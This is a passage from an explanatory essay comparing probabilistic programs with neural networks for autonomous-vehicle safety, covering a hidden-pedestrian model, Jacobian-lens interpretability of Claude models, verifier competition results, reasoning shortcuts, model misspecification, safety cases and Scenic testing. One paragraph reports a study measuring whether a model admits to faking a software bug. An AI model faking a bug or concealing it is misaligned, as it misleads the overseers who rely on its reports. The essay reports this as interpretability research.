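| Two pedestrians, one detected and one behind the van | 0.0270 | 75% |
| One pedestrian, behind the van, and a false report | 0.0075 | 21% |
| Two pedestrians, neither detected, at least one behind the van, and a false report | 0.0014 | 4% |

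The engineer can also check how much the evidence contributed. Before any evidence, the chance that somebody is behind the van is 11.9 per cent. It is 12.1 per cent if the camera reports nobody and 12.9 per cent if it reports one person. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the model's assumptions, mainly the probability that two people cross together. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.2, and lowering the probability of an empty crossing by the same amount, raises the answer from 13 per cent to 20 per cent. In a larger model, the engineer would estimate these effects from sampled worlds and repeated runs, so the results would be approximate.

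Researchers can also trace how a trained network produces some of its answers. An attribution graph shows which internal features contributed to the output for a particular input. Someone still has to work out what each feature represents, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

Gurnee and colleagues, who studied Anthropic's Claude models, developed a cheaper method called the Jacobian lens. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, a vector, and changes that vector layer by layer until it can read off scores for the next word. The lens measures how a small change to a vector in a middle layer would affect what the model writes, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues average this effect over a thousand prompts, which gives a matrix *J* for each layer. For a vector *h* from that layer, the lens computes

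scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*Jh*)),

where *W* is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final vector into word scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The result is a ranked list of words that the vector disposes the model to write.

One prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the readout from the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. This is inference about something unmentioned, but the score beside "spider" measures how disposed the model is to write that word, not the probability that a spider exists.

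A readable word could still be a by-product that plays no part in the answer. To test this, the team swapped the "spider" component of the vectors for the "ant" component and let the calculation continue with everything else unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, the swap produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swap might have worked only because the "spider" component contained a little of "8", so the team also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model works out the animal first.

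This is good evidence that the lens finds real intermediate steps. Two further experiments show why an engineer can't simply read off the reasons for an answer. In one, the team gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was in the readout both times, but only the choice of author depended on it.

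In the other experiment, the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. No number appeared in the readout, and swapping the number components did not move the line break. An engineer therefore can't conclude from a word's presence in the readout that the model used it, or from its absence that the model lacked the information.

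The readable words account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's inner vectors, but this small part drives much of the explicit reasoning. In one test, swapping only the readable part of a concept changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest changed it in 28 per cent. The lens can only name concepts that have a single token (one word or fragment in the model's vocabulary), and its readouts from the first third of the network are mostly noise. It also needs a vocabulary, so it doesn't apply directly to a detector that returns boxes.

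Most of this evidence comes from a company studying its own models. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds invited comments from outside experts, and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Replacing a component

Suppose the car gets a new camera with a false-report rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1. The engineer can calculate the effect before anyone installs the camera by changing one number in line 4. After a single report, the chance that the crossing is empty falls from 22 per cent to 3 per cent. The chance that somebody is behind the van stays at 13 per cent, so the engineer can show whoever is paying for the camera that it would make reports more reliable but would not solve the problem of the van.

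Larger changes can be just as local. *Unifying Logic and Probability* gives a radar-tracking example in which an engineer can extend the model to aircraft that fly in formation, take off or land. This takes small edits to the model and no new mathematical derivations, but inference may become much slower.

Replacing the whole detector is easy if the new one returns boxes in the same format. Replacing part of it is harder, because training has fitted the later layers to the particular numbers the earlier ones produce. An engineer who swaps in a new layer usually has to retrain the network and test it again.

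Researchers can now predict the effects of some changes to the internals of language models. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country for another inside a model, such as France for China, and checked whether the model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. They could also partly predict the failures, which occurred mostly where the original concept had been only weakly present in the readout.

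In another experiment, closer to ordinary maintenance, the team trained Haiku 4.5 to write short reflections on ethical principles when asked, then tested it on tasks where nobody asked for them. On a test of whether it would admit to faking a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 word components related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so these components accounted for most of the training's effect on this behaviour. On a second test, removing such components reversed only part of the improvement.

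These findings come from tests on trained networks. The finding that "spider" carries the middle step rests on a sample of prompts and has known exceptions. Further training can make it false, so engineers would have to repeat the tests for each new version. In the crossing model, somebody wrote line 2 as a definition before the program processed any data, and it applies to every input. New data may change the 0.25, as they change NET-VISA's fitted distributions, but the number will still be the probability that a pedestrian is behind the van.

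### Checking a property for every input

An engineer might require that the model never rule out a hidden person while the van is there. The camera can make only four different reports, so the engineer can easily check them all.

| People reported | Probability of this report | Chance that somebody is behind the van |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.662 | 12.1% |
| 1 | 0.279 | 12.9% |
| 2 | 0.055 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0 |

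The property fails when the camera reports three people. Line 1 allows at most two pedestrians, so the model implies that both are in plain view and the third report is false. On a busy day, it would assign zero probability to anyone being behind the van.

A better first line draws the number of pedestrians from a Poisson distribution with the same average, 0.5. The engineer then can't list every possible report, because there is no limit on how many there are, but a short proof covers them all. When the total number of people is Poisson and each person is independently either behind the van or in the open, the two counts are independent. The number behind the van therefore has a mean of 0.125 whatever the camera reports, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.125), or 11.8 per cent.

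Realistic models rarely allow such a neat argument. The tools that guarantee bounds on a posterior handle small programs, one data set at a time. If a model takes images as evidence, no general tool can check whether its posterior has a given property for every possible image.

Verification tools exist for neural networks, within limits. A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a property, and tries either to prove the property for the whole range or to find an input that violates it. Suppose a network's confidence score is 2 − ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*), where *x* is a change in brightness between −1 and 1, and ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The score has to stay above 0.5. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation puts the score between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove the property. The verifier then splits the range at zero. In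 each half, one ReLU is zero and the other is at most 1, so the score is at least 1 and the property holds.

One split covered infinitely many inputs with two cases. But 30 splits could produce about a billion cases, so the best verifiers rely heavily on tighter bounds that make splitting unnecessary.

In the competition of July 2026, 13 tools attempted 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182, which together make 94 per cent. These are its results on five of the benchmarks:

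| Network | Parameters | Property | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn to advise | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same class if every pixel changes slightly | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same class if pixels change slightly | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
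| Image generator joined to a distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | Estimated distance matches the requested one | 17 minutes | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class if one or more pixels change | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved every property of VGG-16 but failed on 77 of 200 properties of transformers about two thousand times smaller. The size of the input range and the kinds of operation in the network also matter. Even so, Qwen3-4B, the small language model that learned to write improper probabilistic programs, has about 29 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

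For the cut-down YOLO detector, the property to prove is that the network still detects the same object in at least one box, with enough confidence, after any small change to the pixels. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases, with an average time limit of five minutes. This guarantee is stronger than any number of test photographs could give, but it covers only small changes to particular images. It doesn't cover a pedestrian the network missed in the original image, or one in an unusual coat.

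To state a property about the world, engineers have to relate pixels to the objects they show. The image generator in the table does this by turning a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a vehicle. A second part of the network then estimates the distance from the picture. A proof covers every distance in a range, but only for pictures the generator can produce. In effect, the engineers have put a learned model of how the world produces images in front of the network they want to check.

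Training a network with verification in mind also makes proofs easier, but it reduces the network's accuracy. One such network in the competition classified 84 per cent of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66 per cent would stay correct under very small changes. A network trained to resist changes four times as large classified 57 per cent correctly, and 35 per cent could be proved to stay correct under those changes.

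Verifiers, like inference engines, have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. The winner gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The tool in second place, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim of proof is harder to check. ACT reported all 200 properties of the vision transformers as proved, 77 more than the winner did. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, which could have exposed a mistake. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to supply proofs that others can check.

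Rounding creates a further gap because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs on rounded ones. Whether a borderline counterexample holds can therefore depend on the software version, so the organisers fixed one version as the reference. Proofs about probabilistic programs usually assume exact numbers too.

### Fixed steps and random samples

The detector has one clear advantage over most probabilistic models. It takes the same number of steps for every image, and apart from rounding it gives the same answer each time. A property that a verifier proves for the network therefore applies whenever the car uses it. (A chatbot is less predictable, because it usually chooses its words at random from the network's scores.)

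The crossing model is small enough to solve exactly, but a realistic one would need a sampler. Suppose the car slows down if the estimated chance of a hidden person exceeds 10 per cent, and the inference engine has time for 100 independent samples. The correct answer is 13 per cent, and the estimate has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. In about a quarter of runs, the estimate would be 10 per cent or less and the car would not slow down.

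### Networks inside models

Pyro and Gen let an engineer put a neural network inside a model. For example, the crossing model could include a network that generates an image from the positions of the pedestrians and the van, which would let it start from pixels instead of camera reports. Lines 1 and 2 would stay as readable, and the engineer could still ask about people behind the van.

The new part would be as hard to inspect as any other network. If it had learned from daytime pictures, it might give a very low density to images of people in dark clothes at night. The posterior would then be wrong even if every handwritten line were right. The advantages of an explicit model apply only to the parts outside the network, but the engineer knows where the network begins and can test or verify it separately. A network that only supplies proposals to a correct sampler is less of a concern, because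 the sampler corrects for them in the long run.

| Task | Crossing model | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Read one assumption | Read the line; independence and other assumptions in its form take more care | No line to read; tests and probes give partial evidence |
| Ask whether an unseen person exists | Query the posterior: 13% after one report | Needs a trained output for that question |
| Trace an answer | Break it down by possible world and vary the assumptions; approximate in large models | Attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens recover some steps, mainly in language models |
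| Replace one component | Change a line and calculate the effect on every query | Replacing the whole network is easy; changing a part usually means retraining, and internal exchanges work only some of the time |
| Check a property for all inputs | A list or a short proof for small models; no general tool for models of images | Automatic proofs for networks of up to 138 million parameters, mostly about small changes to particular inputs |

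## Whether the model describes the world

Line 2 of the crossing model gives each pedestrian a probability of one quarter of being behind the van. An engineer can prove that the model is proper and bound the error of its answers, but someone has to observe the street to find out whether one pedestrian in four is behind the van.

### What ties a name to a thing

The inference engine does not use the word "Pedestrian". If an engineer replaced it with "Pigeon" throughout the program, every probability would stay the same. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) warned AI researchers about such names, which he called wishful mnemonics. Ireson-Paine's later commentary on the paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains that they describe what a programmer would like the code to do, such as "understand", rather than what it does.

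Wentworth (2022) makes the same complaint about probabilistic models in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a small network in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, and either can make the pavement wet. The network looks easy to understand because its nodes are labelled, but the same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect his sleep. If the labels were random strings, a reader would have to work out what each node stands for, just as with a neuron. Wentworth concludes that we are no better at checking whether a node labelled "tree" represents trees than at checking whether a neuron does.

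He is right that the labels add nothing to the mathematics, but I think he goes too far about the checking. The crossing model also links pedestrians to camera reports, with a detection rate of 0.8. Volunteers can test that figure by walking past the camera, and pigeons would presumably not be detected at the same rate.

Such links may still leave part of the model undetermined. The chance that a pedestrian produces a report is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and other pairs of numbers have the same product:

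| Chance that a pedestrian is behind the van | Detection rate in the open | Chance of a report per pedestrian | Chance of a hidden person after one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 20% |

All three versions make identical predictions about the camera's reports, so no number of reports would help anyone choose between them. The variable BehindVan gets its meaning from some other observation, such as a test of the detection rate in the open or a second camera on the far side of the van.

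The problem is worse when a neural network learns the named variables. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems in which a network turns an image into concepts and hand-written rules turn the concepts into a decision. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and training rewards only correct decisions to stop or go. The network can then learn a "red light" concept that responds to both pedestrians and red lights, and a "pedestrian" concept that never responds. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) gives the example of reusing such concepts in an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then fail to stop for pedestrians.

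| Scene | "Red light" | "Pedestrian" | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | yes | no | stops | goes |
| Pedestrian only | yes | no | stops | goes, wrongly |
| Both | yes | no | stops | goes, wrongly |
| Neither | no | no | goes | goes |

The car makes the right decision in every scene, so its accuracy does not reveal the mistake. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes the same confusion for BDD-OIA, a driving task based on dashcam images. An engineer could even use the hand-written rule to prove that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true. The proof would be valid, but it would not protect anyone, because the network never sets "pedestrian" to true.

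The most direct remedy is to train the network on images in which people have labelled the concepts. Labelling takes a lot of work, but Marconato and colleagues consider preventing shortcuts without it an open problem. Training on the car's task and the ambulance's task together would expose this shortcut, because the two tasks treat pedestrians and red lights differently. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) proposes the more modest remedy of making the system less confident about concepts that the rules and data don't determine.

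The best reply to McDermott for a hand-written model is to compare its hidden variables with independently established facts. NET-VISA accurately located North Korea's 2013 test, which is evidence that its "location" variable tracks where events happen, and would be equally good evidence if the variable were called X17.

### Models too large to read

The crossing model has five lines, and anyone can read it in a minute. But a model with enough knowledge for general intelligence might be as unreadable as a neural network.

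*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023), a LessWrong essay, argues that networks are hard to understand mainly because of what they learn. A language model trained on all kinds of human writing has to represent much of what people write about. 1a3orn predicts that any other system that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would also be very hard to interpret at first. The essay compares people who call networks inscrutable to an astronomer in 1600 who despairs of Tycho Brahe's tables, which Kepler later used to find his laws of planetary motion.

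Commenters disagreed about whether a readable alternative was ever available. One argued in the replies to *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that interpretability researchers assume networks contain higher-level algorithms, so people could try to design those algorithms directly. 1a3orn answered that a readable form of an algorithm may exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, many networks have an exactly equivalent decision tree, but a program that learns decision trees might never find it. Another commenter pointed out that programmers wrote fairly good chess evaluation functions by hand before neural networks replaced them. This example supports both sides, because the hand-written functions worked, but neural networks worked better.

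A short program can still learn a model that is hard to review. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, cites Shane Legg's theorem that a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. Church's program for sorting people into an unknown number of classes shows how this could happen on a small scale. The program is short, but after a million observations it might have thousands of unnamed classes, which a reviewer who approved the program would not have checked.

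Absolute size also matters when comparing a probabilistic program with a network. A reply to Wentworth gives the hypothetical example of a program that needs fewer unlabelled parameters than a network for the same job. The program is clearly easier to understand if it needs 5 and the network needs 5,000, but nobody can read either if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion.

Defenders of explicit models can reply that nobody has to read the whole model at once. Engineers can divide it into modules, test each module's predictions and have experts review the assumptions in their own field. 1a3orn agreed that modules with limited connections would make AI easier to interpret, for example by keeping a system's model of the world separate from its values. But 1a3orn also expected this approach to have limits, because more intelligent animals seem to have more undifferentiated brain tissue.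 A commenter with a background in neuroscience disagreed, arguing that the cortex is much less flexible than people imagine.

NET-VISA is good evidence for modularity at a moderate scale, since evaluators could test its map of past earthquakes separately from the rest of the model. But its many fitted distributions repeat a few kinds of component, and seismologists already understood the physics. No comparable evidence exists for an explicit model with anything like the range of a large language model.

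Larger models are harder to review for two reasons. First, reviewers miss more errors. If one assumption in ten is wrong and reviewers catch 99 per cent of the wrong ones, a model with 50 assumptions has an average of 0.05 undetected errors, while a model with a million has 1,000. Second, evidence connects modules that are separate in the text, so reviewers have to test the modules together as well as read them one by one. For example, line 1 of the crossing model doesn't mention the van, but raising the probability of two pedestrians in that line raised the chance that somebody is behind the van from 13 to 20 per cent.

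### One aircraft, two echoes

An open-universe model can have any number of objects, but the engineer fixes the types of object in advance. If the model has no type for something, the inference engine has to explain its effects with the types the model does have.

Suppose a radar model assumes that each aircraft produces at most one echo per scan, with probability 0.9, and that a false alarm appears nearby with probability 0.05. The model doesn't include reflections. In reality, there is one aircraft, and its signal also bounces off a building, so every scan shows two echoes.

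With one aircraft, the model explains the two echoes as a detection and a false alarm, which has probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. With two aircraft, it explains them as two detections, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each scan therefore favours two aircraft by 0.81/0.045 = 18. If the prior odds of a second aircraft are 1 to 100, they change as follows:

| Scans | Odds of two aircraft against one | Probability of two aircraft |
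|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 to 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.18 to 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 3.24 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

This calculation leaves out the probability densities of the echoes' positions. Including them could well make the result worse, since a false alarm can appear anywhere nearby, while a steady reflection keeps appearing roughly where a second aircraft would be. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a false alarm occurs alongside echoes from two aircraft, and the chance that one aircraft is missed and a false alarm supplies the second echo. Including these two chances lowers the factor of 18 to about 17.3 and the final odds to about 52 to 1.

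The conclusion changes if the engineer adds reflections to the model. Suppose a reflection is five times as likely as a second aircraft before the radar data arrive, and an aircraft and its reflection each produce an echo with probability 0.9. Both explanations then give two echoes a probability of 0.81, so the odds stay at 5 to 1 in favour of a reflection. After three scans, the probability of two aircraft is 17 per cent instead of 98. The number of echoes cannot distinguish the two explanations, but the positions of the echoes might, because a second aircraft can turn away from the first.

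NET-VISA similarly assumes that each event produces at most one detection per wave type at a station. If the station software registered the same wave twice, the model would have to treat the second detection as a false alarm, a different type of wave or part of another event.

A model can include a limited way to discover new kinds. The program that groups fox photographs could also treat the number of species as unknown, and infer a new species from animals of an unusual size. But it would describe every species by the same two properties, size and colouring. If the new animals differed only in their calls, the program could not represent the difference.

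Software that invents its own types and properties would be a fuller solution. Russell wrote in *Unifying Logic and Probability* that generating new predicates and functions was harder than learning a model's parameters, and that little was known about making it computationally feasible. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of machines that automate science, King (2026) says that inventing concepts the designers did not specify "remains unresolved". A language model can add a type for reflections to a program, but something has to prompt it to consider reflections, and someone then has to check that the revised program describes the world correctly.

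### Why more data may not help

The radar model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model concentrates on the model's closest match to the true distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The posterior therefore becomes more certain of a wrong answer as data accumulate.

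For example, in the tenant's model, the flat upstairs has one to four residents, and each walks about in the evening with probability one half. Suppose the flat really has two residents, and on one evening in five a visitor walks about too. Over 40 typical evenings, the tenant hears nobody on 8, one person on 18, two people on 12 and three people on 2.

The model has no visitors, so hearing three people rules out one or two residents. That leaves three and four. A silent evening is twice as probable with three residents as with four, and an evening with one walker is 1.5 times as probable. Two walkers are equally probable either way, and three are half as probable. The evidence favours three residents by

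2⁸ × 1.5¹⁸ × (1/2)² ≈ 94,600.

The prior was twice as high for three residents as for four, so the posterior odds are about 190,000 to 1 in favour of three. The right answer is two, which has probability zero under the model. Another 40 evenings would make the tenant more confident that there are three.

Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart extended this theory to models with infinitely many parameters. They also showed that a misspecified model can give uncertainty intervals of the wrong width, even when they are centred on the right value. Suppose an engineer assumes that an instrument's errors have a standard deviation of 1 when the true figure is 3. As the engineer takes more readings, their average gets closer to the true value and the interval gets narrower. But however many readings the engineer takes, an interval that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time does so only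 49 per cent of the time.

A misspecified model can still give some correct answers. If the two residents were a couple who always walked about together, the tenant would hear either nobody or two people. The model's closest match would then be two residents, which is correct, but the model would wrongly predict exactly one walker on half of all evenings. An engineer therefore needs to know which answers people will rely on before deciding whether an error in the model matters.

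### Checking a model against data

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. With three residents, the model predicts that 40 evenings will include 5 silent ones, 15 with one walker, 15 with two and 5 with three. The real counts were 8, 18, 12 and 2. A standard chi-squared test does not flag this mismatch, because chance alone would produce one at least as large about 19 per cent of the time. The total number of walkers gives stronger evidence of a poor fit. The model predicts 60 and the tenant heard 48, and the probability of a total that low is about 2 per cent.

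The result therefore depends on what the engineer decides to compare and how much data there is. In the radar example, two real aircraft would produce exactly two echoes on 78 per cent of scans. Three such scans in a row have a probability of 47 per cent, so a check finds nothing wrong when the odds of a second aircraft have reached 58 to 1. After 20 in a row, the probability has dropped to 0.7 per cent and the engineer has good reason to be suspicious. By then, an air traffic controller may have spent several minutes directing traffic around an aircraft that doesn't exist.

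Held-out data are observations that the engineer keeps back while fitting the model and then uses to score its predictions. They are good at exposing a model that has memorised its training data. In the flat example, however, they would favour the wrong answer, three residents. The average log score per evening would be about −1.26 for three residents and −1.54 for four, and two residents would score minus infinity as soon as the tenant heard three people. A model that included visitors could score −1.19, but the engineer would have to write that model to discover the improvement. Held-out camera reports also couldn't separate the three versions of the crossing model, because all three make the same predictions. And if all the data come from the same summer, they can't show how well the model predicts the winter.

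Engineers can add a catch-all component, a vague alternative that covers whatever the rest of the model doesn't. Suppose the tenant allows that one evening in twenty is abnormal, with any number of walkers from zero to four equally likely. The two evenings with three walkers then no longer rule out two residents, and the posterior for two residents, which is the right answer, rises from zero to 71 per cent even though the tenant never thought of visitors.

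The same approach fails with the radar. Suppose the engineer adds "something else" as an alternative with the same prior as a second aircraft, and makes zero, one, two or three echoes equally likely under it. Two echoes then have a probability of 0.25 under "something else" and 0.81 under two aircraft. After three scans with two echoes each, the second aircraft is 34 times as probable as "something else". A vague alternative spreads its probability over many outcomes, so it becomes less probable than any specific explanation that fits the data well, including a false one.

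Generalised Bayesian updating changes the rule for combining the prior with the evidence. One version raises the probability of each observation to a power between zero and one, so that the evidence counts for less. With a power of one half, each radar scan favours two aircraft by a factor of √18 ≈ 4.2 instead of 18. The probability of two aircraft after three scans is then 43 per cent instead of 98 per cent. But after six scans the odds reach 58 to 1, the same as ordinary updating gives after three, so the method gives someone three more scans to notice the problem. It would cause the same delay if there really were a second aircraft. The power is also difficult to choose, because the right value depends on how wrong the model is.

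Other robust methods limit the influence of individual observations that are very improbable under the model. They work well against occasional faults, such as a sensor that sends one absurd reading a day. They would do little for the radar, because two echoes are what a pair of aircraft would normally produce.

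## Building a safety case on a probabilistic program

An engineer who can't rule out a mistake in the model still has to decide whether the car may drive on. A safety case is a structured argument for such a decision, with evidence for each step. When the decision depends on a probability, the argument needs all four claims: the model is proper, the engine is correct, the answer is accurate enough, and the model describes the world.

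### One decision at a crossing

Suppose a car may proceed if the probability that a person is in its path is at most 1 in 10,000. Its inference engine returns guaranteed lower and upper bounds on that probability, as the tools of Zaiser and colleagues do for small discrete programs.

| Bounds on the probability | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.00002 to 0.00008 | Proceed, because even the upper bound is below the threshold |
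| 0.00002 to 0.0003 | No verdict, because the right answer could be on either side |
| 0.0002 to 0.0003 | Do not proceed |

If there is no verdict, the car should slow down until the engine has narrowed the bounds or the camera has supplied more evidence.

These numbers are illustrative. A real threshold would probably have to be stricter, because a fleet that made a million such decisions a day, each at exactly this threshold, would drive towards a person about 100 times a day.

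The bounds in the first row assume that the model is right. Now suppose there is a 0.001 chance that it is badly wrong on this occasion, and assume the worst in that case, namely that somebody is certainly in the path. The upper bound becomes

0.999 × 0.00008 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.00108.

This is almost 11 times the threshold, and doubt about the model accounts for 93 per cent of it. Better inference would hardly help. Even if the engine could prove that the probability under the model was exactly 0.00002, the total would still be 0.00102.

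To pass with the original bounds, the engineer would have to reduce the chance of a badly wrong model to about 1 in 50,000. One way to support that figure is to compare the model with what people later established at real crossings. If the crossings were independent and typical of those the car will meet, the engineer would need about 150,000 of them with no bad errors to have 95 per cent confidence.

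The engineer could also replace the worst-case assumption. Suppose evidence showed that even when the model is badly wrong, somebody is in the path at most one time in 100. The doubt would then add only 0.00001, and the total of 0.00009 would pass. A separate sensor that stops the car could help provide this evidence, as long as it doesn't fail in the same conditions as the model. Heavy rain, for example, might affect both.

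| Claim | What goes wrong if it is false | Evidence that would reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model is proper | The bounds don't refer to a meaningful probability | A proof, or a language whose checker rejects improper programs |
| The engine is correct | The bounds may exclude the right answer | Machine-checked proofs, and tests on models with known answers |
| The answer is accurate enough | The bounds lie on both sides of the threshold | More computation, a better method or more sensor data |
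| The model describes the world | The right answer under the model is wrong for the street | Labelled observations, an independent sensor, and a monitor that flags data the model makes improbable |

Doubt about the engine needs the same treatment as doubt about the model. If a sampling method gives a correct upper bound 99.9 per cent of the time, its errors can add as much as another 0.001 under the same worst-case rule.

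### Generating test scenes with Scenic

Dangerous crossings are rare, and nobody wants to create them on public roads, so engineers do much of their testing in simulators. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, presented a probabilistic language for describing what to simulate. The team includes Sanjit Seshia, one of Russell's collaborators on the fellowship project. In slightly simplified Scenic, a scene with a hidden pedestrian might look like this:

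```
ego = Car
van = Car offset by (Range(2, 4), Range(10, 20))
person = Pedestrian beyond van by Range(1, 3)
require (distance from ego to person) > 15
```

The word `ego` marks the car under test. The van stands 2 to 4 metres to its right and 10 to 20 metres ahead, and the pedestrian is behind the van as seen from the car. Each run of the program draws a new scene, and Scenic discards any scene that breaks the requirement.

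A BLOG user typically infers from data which objects produced them, whereas a Scenic user generates data from the program. Scenic has no conditional branching outside the behaviour of moving agents, and for one experiment the team wrote separate scenarios for one, two, three and four cars. These restrictions let the software rule out many impossible positions before sampling. The scenarios the team tried needed at most several hundred attempts per valid scene, which took a few seconds.

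The team used Scenic to find and correct a weakness in a car-detecting neural network, which did poorly when one car partly hid another. Replacing 250 of its 5,000 training images with Scenic images of overlapping cars raised its precision (the share of its detections that were correct) on such scenes from 62.8 to 68.9 per cent. Performance on the original test set stayed about the same. The size of the gain is uncertain because results varied by several percentage points across the eight training runs.

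Another experiment tested a simulated driving agent that turned right while another car ran a red light. The agent had to stay more than 5 metres from the other car. It failed in about 21 per cent of 2,000 tests on one map and 17 per cent of 2,000 on another. Every test included a driver running a red light, at a speed drawn uniformly between 5 and 12 metres per second, so these rates don't estimate how often the agent would fail in traffic. To estimate that, an engineer would need evidence about how often drivers run red lights and how fast they go when they do.

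*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulation with tests of a real car on a track. A pedestrian dummy hesitated while crossing in front of the car. The team simulated 1,294 versions of the scene, of which 2 per cent were unsafe, and chose seven to repeat on the track.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|
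| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision with the dummy |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 5 | 0 |

Simulation was therefore a good way to find dangerous cases, but much weaker evidence of safety. In one scene, the car came within 5.85 metres of the pedestrian in simulation but within 1.94 metres on the track, measured from the centre of the car. The team concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

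Of the 15 track runs that simulation had classed as safe, 14 were safe. Even if the runs were independent and took place under identical conditions, the true failure rate could be as high as 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half a day for about 25 runs. At that rate, 150,000 runs would take 6,000 days.

Researchers continue to use Scenic. *ScenicRules* (2026) builds a driving benchmark on it, and *VAST* (2026) connects it to Autoware, an open-source self-driving system.

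### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) turns Scenic tests into part of an assurance case, or structured safety argument. The engineer divides a system into components and writes a contract for each, stating what the component guarantees under given assumptions. The evidence for a contract may be a set of simulations, a formal proof in the proof assistant Lean, or an explicit assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification.

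The main example is an emergency brake with three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera that uses a neural network, has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. If the true distance is 20 metres and the radar and laser report 19 and 21, the median lies between 19 and 21 whatever the camera reports. The engineer can therefore prove that the median is accurate when both conditions hold, without analysing the neural network.

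With this proof, the engineer can reserve simulations for harder conditions. Suppose the proof covers 80 per cent of scenes, and the software can identify these from the starting scene. With time for 1,000 simulations, the engineer can draw about 5,000 scenes and simulate only the 1,000 or so that the proof does not cover. If none fails, the lower bound on the system's success rate is 99.94 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Without the proof, 1,000 successful simulations would give a lower bound of 99.70 per cent.

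ScenicProver combines the guarantees for different components by adding their allowed failure probabilities. If the distance is accurate with probability at least 0.995 and the brakes respond properly with probability at least 0.99, both hold with probability at least 0.985. This bound holds even if the failures tend to happen together. ScenicProver multiplies the confidence levels, assuming the pieces of evidence are independent, so two results at 99.9 per cent confidence give a combined confidence of 99.8 per cent.

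The result can't be stronger than its weakest necessary part. In the example, Vin and colleagues assume that full braking slows the car as specified with probability at least 99 per cent. An argument that relies on this figure has to allow for failure one time in 100, which is far more often than 1 in 10,000. The guarantees also apply only to the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. But the assurance case lists every assumption, so a reviewer can find the ones that need better evidence.

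### Running inference inside a controller

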